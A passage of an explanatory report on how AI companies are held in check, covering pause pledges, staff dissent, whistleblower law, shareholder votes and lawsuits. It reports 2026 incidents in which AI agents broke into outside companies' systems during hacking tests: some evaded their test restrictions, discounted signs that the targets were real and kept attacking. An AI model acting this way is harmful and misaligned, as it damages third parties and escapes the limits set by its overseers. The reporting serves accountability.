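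Promises to stop are much harder to keep. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Google and Meta have income from other businesses, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, but this doesn't seem to have protected their pledges, which is what the race models predict.

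Companies with weaker pledges may still pause, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face. The changes also make the older scores less useful. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's framework from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with a version that the Future of Life Institute criticises for weakening its pledges on pauses, so some of the promises behind the 34% may no longer exist.

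Google and xAI both released an important model without the safety report that outsiders expected. In July 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports for its major new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in late March 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and published the report only some weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 without a report in July 2025, despite a commitment in its safety framework to share test results. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

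### Break-ins during tests in 2026

The closest thing to a direct comparison of conduct came in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other companies' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In most of these cases, the testing firm Irregular had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, but in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions themselves.

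Neither size nor other sources of income prevented the accidents. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been monitoring their models in real time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). The companies differed much more in what they did afterwards.

| Company | How it found out | Time until the public knew of its role | Who checked its account |
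|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face case) | Its own security alert, after the victim had announced a break-in | 2 days | A security company and two AI research groups |
| Anthropic (first three cases) | Its own search of test records, after OpenAI's announcement | 6 days | An AI research group agreed to investigate |
| Meta | Apparently from Irregular, in late July | One to two weeks | No outside reviewer named |
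| Google | From Irregular, in late July | About seven weeks | No outside reviewer named |

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion two days after its alert, but this is less impressive than it looks, because Hugging Face was already investigating and OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The next day, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, its staff made the connection on 20 July, and it told the public on 21 July.

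The warning signs that OpenAI's engineers saw in May also did not reach the right people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant those signs were. An AI-only firm can evidently lose track of a warning as easily as a large bureaucracy can.

Outsiders could check OpenAI's account unusually well. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face published its own 23-page account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate what had happened on the networks, and OpenAI's safety committee oversaw the internal review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the models' behaviour. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its full technical report.

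Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose its incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its records on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. On 27 July it told the affected organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published its account. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent. But the incidents went back to April, so it had missed the earliest for about three months. The announcement also helped Anthropic's image by listing several ways in which its incidents compared well with OpenAI's.

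Some of that account was too favourable. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some tests, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now thought the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly.

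Meta confirmed its incident in the first week of August, around the time the news site The Information reported it. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's first statement "very brief and vague".

Google waited longest to tell the public. In late July, Irregular told Google that its models had entered three companies' systems in May. Google informed the companies and the federal authorities, but it did not tell the public until The Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents in September. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it discovered the mistake. Heather Adkins, a Google vice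 president, said the model had "acted appropriately".

Anthropic's experience is a reason to be careful with that explanation. In July, Anthropic had also pointed out that its newest model stopped after identifying its target as real. When its researchers later re-ran parts of the test, the model usually continued the attack, so they concluded that it might have stopped by luck the first time. One good outcome is weak evidence of what a model would do the next time, and outsiders cannot question that evidence if the company keeps the incident private.

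Both AI-only firms disclosed faster than both diversified ones, but a random order would produce that result one time in six, so it is weak evidence about the two types of company. Incident counts are also weak evidence of carelessness, because the companies ran different tests and put different amounts of effort into searching their records. Outsiders also examined some models more closely than others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found 19 unauthorised actions in its own tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos model and two by an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

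Google's silence shows a weakness in the argument from reputation. A well-known company has a reason to prevent accidents, but it also has a reason to keep quiet about any that happen. The law may do little to counteract this at a very large company. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose what would matter to investors, and three break-ins that did no lasting damage would barely affect Alphabet's finances. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September, Google had known about its incidents for at least six weeks, but the public debating that call had not heard of them.

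## Staff as a check on AI companies

Staff at AI companies see test results, incidents and unreleased models before most outsiders do, and many of them can judge what they see. Few people have trained a frontier model, so a company would struggle to replace those who have. Staff who think their company is being reckless can leave or object, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice" in 1970. He noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first.

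Staff can't order anyone to stop, though. Their influence depends on what managers would lose by ignoring them.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In September 2017 Google won a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts interpret drone footage. Reporters revealed it the following March, and employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Fortune (2018), they wanted Google to cancel the work and to enforce a policy of never building "warfare technology". More than 3,000 had signed by April, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company hoped to prevent a rebellion.

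The concession cost Google little money. The contract was worth $9 million. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, but even that was less than 0.2% of Alphabet's annual revenue at the time.

Staff got only part of the policy they had asked for. On 7 June Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance. Google would still do non-combat work for the military, and Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Project Maven continued with another supplier. By 2026 the US military had reportedly used it for targeting in the war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

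On 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to pursue certain AI applications, including weapons, after six years and eight months. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, reported that a spokesperson answered their questions with a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. Managers had written the pledge, so they could delete it without asking the people who had campaigned for it.

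### Gag clauses and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat, although Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. Within days, OpenAI apologised, released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take anyone's earned shares. The objectors had little leverage beyond publicity, but OpenAI had almost nothing to lose by meeting their demand, and the clause was hard to defend.

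Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter on 4 June called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal.

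More than two years later, some of Google DeepMind's British staff found a lifetime ban on criticism in their own contracts. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, mentioned the ban in a BBC interview on 21 October 2026, and colleagues then checked their contracts. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who left. The clause no longer binds new employees after they leave, but Google did not amend existing contracts. British law already voids any term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, for example about a danger to health and safety. One employee still thought the clause would intimidate people, even if no court would enforce it.

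### Military contracts in 2025 and 2026

The removal of the weapons pledge revived the older dispute. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London wanted to join the Communication Workers Union. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

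Many of OpenAI's staff objected to a deal the company had made, at least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Staff and customers complained at the same time, so nobody can tell which group persuaded him.

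Google's staff achieved less. Close to 600 signed a letter against its Pentagon deal in April, and the number later reached about 1,000. Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Lawyers who compared the public details of the two contracts told Nolan that Google's looked weaker. Google's contract obliges the company to adjust its safety filters if the government asks and, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, gives it no right to veto lawful uses.

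The tactic that worked in 2018 failed in 2026 partly because far fewer people took part. The 3,000 who signed the Maven petition were about 3.5% of Alphabet's workforce, and the 1,000 who signed in 2026 were about 0.5%. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also made people more afraid for their jobs, and in 2024 Google had fired 28 employees who protested against a cloud contract with Israel. Google could also point out that its rivals had accepted the same terms, and Anthropic's treatment had just shown how a company might suffer for refusing.

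DeepMind's London staff have since sought more formal power through union recognition. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members there, 98% backed asking Google to recognise the union, though that figure excludes staff who had not joined. They want Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. After talks with management failed, two unions asked a government committee on 12 November to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot, covering about 1,200 people, had not taken place by the start of December.

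Even if the organisers win, British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). A right to refuse a project might qualify, but a company-wide ban on weapons probably would not. The organisers' stronger threat is a "research strike", in which staff would stop improving Google's Gemini models. A month without progress on Gemini could lose Google customers, whereas signatures cost it nothing. Liguori came to the same view and said after resigning that staff "should have gone on strike this year", according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

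### Warnings about the models themselves

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement had 1,171 signatures at an early count and more than 1,300 by September. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, so it was hardly a staff revolt against management. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, which was easy because it required nothing of them directly. Google gave a noncommittal reply. Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed the approach, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

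Jacob Coxon made a sharper criticism on 8 September, after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon resigned with a series of posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon urged other researchers to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that the technology was coming anyway.

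Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Both kept their jobs, at least initially, so Anthropic evidently tolerates more dissent than many companies would.

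Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after Coxon's posts. The timing suggests that the posts may have hurried him, but he had already signed the July statement, and the break-ins gave him reason enough. There is even less evidence that the protest stopped a training run. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than its best public one.

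Coxon also wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger but want to build powerful AI first because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Staff who believe this can be sincerely alarmed and still keep building and oppose a pause by their own company.

By November, employees were also alarmed about particular models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes disputes inside the two companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve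 security.

Two dozen unnamed people cannot show how common a view is among thousands of employees, and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than average. Their account still matters because some insiders want to keep future models for the companies' own use. If that happened, customers and most outside researchers would never see those models, and employees would be almost the only people who could raise an alarm.

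### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these employees legal protection. It forbids developers of the largest models from punishing staff who report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors on the reports every quarter. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

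The law makes part of OpenAI's 2024 concession permanent, because no developer may use a contract to prevent these reports. It also answers the right-to-warn signatories' complaint, since the danger need not be illegal. But it has large gaps:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon, who worked on training, might not have qualified.
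- It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. It does not protect posts on social media or conversations with reporters, so Hubinger and the sources for the November story could not rely on it.
- Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it does little for an engineer who objects to a Pentagon contract.

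The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors nationwide, whatever their role, and would protect reports of serious dangers to public safety and breaches of federal law. People who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and companies could not use contracts to make workers waive these rights. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then. After the November story, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

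Even when staff are protected for giving a warning, nobody has to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that staff challenge decisions before the company makes them, with their names visible only to an outside supervisor. They also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. That number would be a better measure of staff influence than any petition, but SB 53 does not require companies to publish it.

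### Giving staff a vote

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras wants staff to have power over decisions as well as protection when they complain. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), she argues that companies can buy a departing employee's silence with generous severance, and that regulators will always learn about a new system later than the people building it. Developers also keep revising a system's purpose as they build it, so a rule written in advance soon no longer fits. She concludes that the check must come from inside the company, from the workers who know most about the system.

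Ferreras proposes adding a second chamber, elected by staff, alongside the board that shareholders elect. Both chambers would have to approve major strategic decisions, and they would choose the top managers together. The plan goes further than German law because shareholders could not outvote staff. In Germany's largest companies, staff elect half of the supervisory board, but the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who has the casting vote.

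One objection is that many AI researchers own shares, which gives them a financial interest in moving quickly. Ferreras calls workers "labour investors" to distinguish them from investors of capital, but at OpenAI or Anthropic the same person is often both. Her plan would still do little harm if the staff chamber could only block releases, since at worst it would approve everything the board approved. Letting it help choose the chief executive is riskier. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. A staff chamber with a say in appointments could have used a formal right to keep him in office, whatever the board's reasons for dismissing him.

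A chamber that votes by majority would also overrule a worried minority. The 1,000 people who opposed Google's Pentagon deal would have lost such a vote unless many silent colleagues agreed with them. A veto at one company would not bind its competitors, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon. The proposal is most promising for decisions where staff know things the board doesn't and have little money at stake themselves, such as whether a test was good enough to rely on.

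### Size or scarce skills

The record gives little support to one argument for trusting large firms, that they have more employees who might object or leak. Google was much bigger in 2026 than in 2018, but its staff had less influence. OpenAI dropped its exit clause within days and agreed to reopen its Pentagon deal, while Google left the gag clause in existing contracts and defended its own deal. These are only a few cases, and OpenAI was under heavier public pressure, but they suggest that staff have more influence at AI-only firms. A walkout by a hundred researchers would threaten OpenAI's whole business. Alphabet's advertising income, which would let it hold back a risky model, would also help it survive a walkout.

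Whether staff succeed seems to depend at least as much on what they ask for as on where they work. They have won when their demand required little of the company or when others with power wanted the same thing. For example, OpenAI shelved an erotic chatbot in March 2026 after both employees and investors grew uneasy, according to Fortune (2026).

Staff leverage depends more on scarce skills than on size, because managers fear losing people they can't replace. But a researcher who leaves one AI company can usually join another, which may be no more careful, so threatening to quit restrains a company only when many people do it together. That leverage may also be temporary. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already shrinking teams and making it harder to push back as staff did in 2018. If AI takes over much of AI research, as the people who signed the July statement expect,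 companies will need fewer of the employees they now fear losing.

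## Shareholders, courts and public opinion as checks

Shareholders, prosecutors and the public don't depend on an AI company for their jobs, so they can object more freely than its staff. But they know much less about what happens inside the company. The claim about size relies on these outsiders as well as on staff.

### How a shareholder proposal works

Anyone who owns a modest amount of stock in an American listed company can ask the other shareholders to vote on a request to its board. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, requires the company to include the request in the voting papers it sends to every shareholder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the shareholder must have held $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. The request and its supporting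 argument can't exceed 500 words. The company may leave it out on any of 13 grounds, for example if it concerns ordinary business.

By some estimates, 98% of shareholder proposals are only advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they win a majority. Shareholders also withdraw many proposals before the vote, often because the company has agreed to part of what they asked for. Many of these deals are private, so the votes understate shareholders' influence by an unknown amount.

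People who bought Anthropic shares when it listed can't use the rule until November 2027, and its founders will then be able to outvote them on most matters.

### Votes on AI

Shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has fallen. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports average support of 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

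At companies that their founders control, these totals understate outside investors' support for proposals the founders oppose. The share of outside votes in favour is the total divided by the fraction of votes that outsiders cast. If the founders cast 50% of the votes, all against a proposal, a 20% total means that 40% of the outside votes were in favour. With the same total, that share is half if the founders cast 60% of the votes and two-thirds if they cast 70%.

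Meta is close to the last case. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes, but his share of the votes cast is larger because many other shareholders don't vote. In 2022, a proposal for a report on how Meta polices content got 19.2% of the votes cast. As You Sow's *Meta Platforms Inc (formerly Facebook)* (2021) reports this as 63.1% of independent votes, which implies that insiders cast about 70% of the total.

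The table below applies the same arithmetic to AI proposals. The estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and, for Meta, from corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Both assume the controlling shareholders cast all their votes with the board.

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Year | All votes | Outside votes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on the data used to train AI | 2026 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
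| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 2026 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 2026 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta | Report on the data used to train AI | 2026 | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta | Data protection and AI chatbots | 2026 | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon | Report on data centres, AI and climate targets | 2026 | 18.4% | No founder control |
| Microsoft | Report on the data used to train AI | 2024 | 36.2% | No founder control |
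| Microsoft | Report on the data used to train AI | 2025 | 13.4% | No founder control |

None of the Alphabet or Meta proposals in the table would have passed on outside votes alone, and Microsoft has no controlling founder, so founder control does not explain these defeats. At Microsoft, support for the report on AI data fell in a year from 36.2%, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, to 13.4%, according to Microsoft. Outside investors will oppose a board when they care enough about an issue. In 2026, about 96% of them at Alphabet and 85% at Meta backed giving every share one vote.

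Glass Lewis thinks investors prefer to let boards decide how to oversee AI unless someone has identified a clear problem. The kinds of proposals on the ballot may also explain part of the fall in average support. For example, a request for a report on censorship in generative AI got 0.69% of the vote at Microsoft.

None of the proposals in the table would have let anyone delay a model. The proposal about Alphabet's audit committee came closest to changing who oversees AI. Alphabet opposed it partly on the grounds that the company had created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, which met once that year. Alphabet may have created that committee to satisfy investors, but the vote can't show that.

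Microsoft's shareholders vote on several proposals on 8 December 2026. One is about whether customers such as armed forces misuse the company's AI and cloud services. It got over 26% of the vote the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The others are about climate, data operations in conflict regions, and whether the same person should be both chair and chief executive.

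### The rule itself may go

On 16 September, the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal the proposal rule, arguing that it exceeds the commission's legal authority and intrudes on state law. SEC staff used to give an opinion when a company wanted to leave a proposal out, and most companies and shareholders accepted it. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and the rest on 14 August 2026, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026).

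Rule 14a-8 remains in force for now. Public comment on the proposal to rescind it closed on 20 November. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), the SEC will probably approve the proposal because Republican presidents appointed all the current commissioners, though lawsuits may follow. Without the rule, state law and each company's own documents would decide whether shareholders could make proposals. Investors could still contact other shareholders at their own expense, but most people with $2,000 of stock could not afford to.

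Amazon provides an early example of the effect. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals, and four of them still reached a vote. In 2026, without SEC staff to object, it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Microsoft, by contrast, has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

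### Pension funds and carbon emissions

The best evidence that investors can change a company's conduct comes from climate policy. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2023), in *Divestment and Engagement*, studied 24 large American public pension funds and the greenhouse gas emissions of 685 listed companies between 2010 and 2021. They counted a fund as green if Democrats controlled it. When green funds' stake in a company rose by one percentage point, its plants' emissions fell by about 3% over four years. There was no such fall when other pension funds increased their stakes.

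Shive and Forster could not rule out that funds buy companies that are already cleaner. Kahn and colleagues addressed this by studying changes in ownership that had nothing to do with emissions. For instance, a fund can become green because a state elects a new governor. A fund whose property investments rise in value may also have to buy shares in every sector to rebalance its portfolio.

The effect was stronger for funds known for pressing managers than for passive ones, so persuasion seems to matter more than ownership alone. Companies made the cuts mainly by producing less at their dirtiest plants. That is encouraging for AI, because delaying a model also means giving up sales. But other producers may have made up for the lost output, just as a rival could release a similar model. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Heath and others in which socially responsible mutual funds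 made no significant difference to toxic releases.

Shareholders would find AI companies harder to hold to account. American law requires large plants to report their emissions every year, so a pension fund can check whether a company has kept a promise to cut them, but nobody publishes a comparable number for the danger of an AI model. Shareholder influence would also cost more. One per cent of Anthropic was worth about $16 billion in early December 2026, nearly a sixth of the value of all the stock that CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, held at the end of 2020.

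### Meta and child safety

Meta's investors have raised concerns about child safety since 2019. According to Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), most independent votes backed child-safety proposals in 2021 (56%), 2022 (57%), 2023 (54%) and 2024 (59%), but Zuckerberg's votes defeated all four. The 56% in 2021 was only 17.26% of all votes, according to PRI's *Child Exploitation Online at FACEBOOK, INC*.

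Proxy Impact's account of Meta's conduct draws on internal documents that emerged through lawsuits, though Proxy Impact campaigns on the issue and is not neutral. In 2019 Meta stopped a study that had found lower rates of anxiety, depression and loneliness among people who gave up its platforms for a week. Zuckerberg later rejected a formal proposal to ban beauty filters that Meta's researchers had linked to harm among teenagers.

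Meta started to lose in court on 24 March 2026, when a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety. The next day a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligent design. A Delaware court also ruled that month that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against such claims, because the claims arose from deliberate design choices. Insurers have little reason to encourage companies to prevent harms that their policies don't cover.

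A coalition of states sued Meta in 2023. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. It must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). A separate deal with Texas for more than $1 billion brings the maximum to about $18 billion.

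Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion. The settlement's guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of that revenue. Florida's attorney general called the deal "peanuts" and did not join it.

The changes to Meta's products may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for under-18s that only a parent can lift, a block on use between midnight and 6am, and a ban on cosmetic-procedure filters for that age group. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement needed a court's approval.

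The timing suggests that the states and the courts brought about the change, not the shareholders. In May 2026, two months after the verdicts, a proposal for a report on tying executives' pay to child safety got 3.4% of all votes and about 11% of outside votes. Investors may have disliked the pay idea itself, but they were hardly leading the campaign that summer. The European Commission had added to the pressure in April with a preliminary finding that could lead to a fine of up to $12 billion. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) credits advocates, families and attorneys general. Earlier shareholder proposals may have helped them by keeping the issue in the news.

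The lawsuit also gave the states a power that shareholders lacked, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, while Zuckerberg could refuse the reports shareholders asked for. But the process was slow. Proxy Impact says Meta knew in 2017, nine years before the settlement, that its products were addictive to children. The states could wait that long for a remedy because the harm built up gradually and left many victims and records, but they would not have that time in a sudden catastrophe.

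### What listing reveals

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business, its finances, the people who control it and the main risks to investors. After listing, it must keep reporting. Investors who lose money on shares sold under a misleading prospectus can sue the company without proving it meant to deceive them. If they sue for fraud over later statements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

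Anthropic's prospectus disclosed how the founders would keep control and put Dario Amodei's 2025 pay at nearly $18 million, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests. This warning could protect a cautious board, because investors who later complain about a delayed model will have bought their shares knowing a delay was possible.

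The same logic can protect a reckless company, because securities law requires companies to be honest about risks that matter to investors but not to reduce them. A company could warn that its models might cause serious harm, release them anyway and still comply with the law. It also does not have to publish every test result or near miss, as Google showed by staying silent about its models' break-ins.

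From the public's point of view, securities suits also compensate the wrong people. If a company hides a dangerous flaw and its shares fall when the truth comes out, investors who overpaid can recover money. Anyone the flaw injured has to bring a separate case.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

OpenAI is not listed, so the public can't buy its shares or vote on its conduct, but states and individuals can still sue it. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says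 it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

These are allegations, and the states may lose. If the cases take as long as the one against Meta, they will end in about 2029, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models in question several times. The suits could still make OpenAI more careful in the meantime, because it has a lot to lose.

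The suits also weaken one argument for listed companies, because prosecutors can sue a private company just as easily and have so far achieved more than shareholders have. A larger company has more users who can come to harm, draws more attention from prosecutors, and can afford both to pay damages and to fight for years in court.

### Whom people trust with AI

Voters elect most state attorneys general, so public opinion can influence AI companies through the courts even when their boards ignore it. Surveys give some idea of what the public wants.

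Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop AI "in the best interests of the public". About half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%). Confidence in technology companies was slightly lower, and it was lowest for Facebook, three months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke.

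AI researchers had a different view of the military. In 2019 Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and moderate trust in most Western technology companies. They had little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook.

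Both surveys predate ChatGPT. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the public, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among experts, the figures were 55% and 53%. So people who distrust companies don't necessarily want the government to take over.

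Pew's questions did not offer an independent body as an alternative. Gallup came closer in spring 2025, when it asked just over 3,000 American adults who should test AI systems for safety. Independent experts were the most popular answer, at 72%. Fewer than half chose the government, and fewer still chose the companies. This is the clearest public support for the independence claim, but the question was about testing, not about who should have the power to stop a release. "Independent experts" is also a flattering description, and an actual organisation with a budget, a political history and past mistakes might get less support.

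A body that overrules a trillion-dollar company will need public support to survive the fight that follows. But a survey measures what people believe about an organisation, and most respondents have never seen how it makes decisions. Americans ranked the military near the top for trust in 2018, yet public bodies have broken environmental rules more often than companies doing the same work. Beliefs can also go out of date. Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey trusted a nonprofit developer about as much as technology companies, but the nonprofit given as an example was OpenAI, which created a for-profit arm in 2019.

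## Earlier attempts to place a mission above investors

Staff, shareholders and courts can push a board to change its mind, but the founders of three companies wanted mission guardians who could overrule investors. DeepMind's founders never got them. OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's did, but at each company most of the guardians lost their seats after an open fight with investors.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

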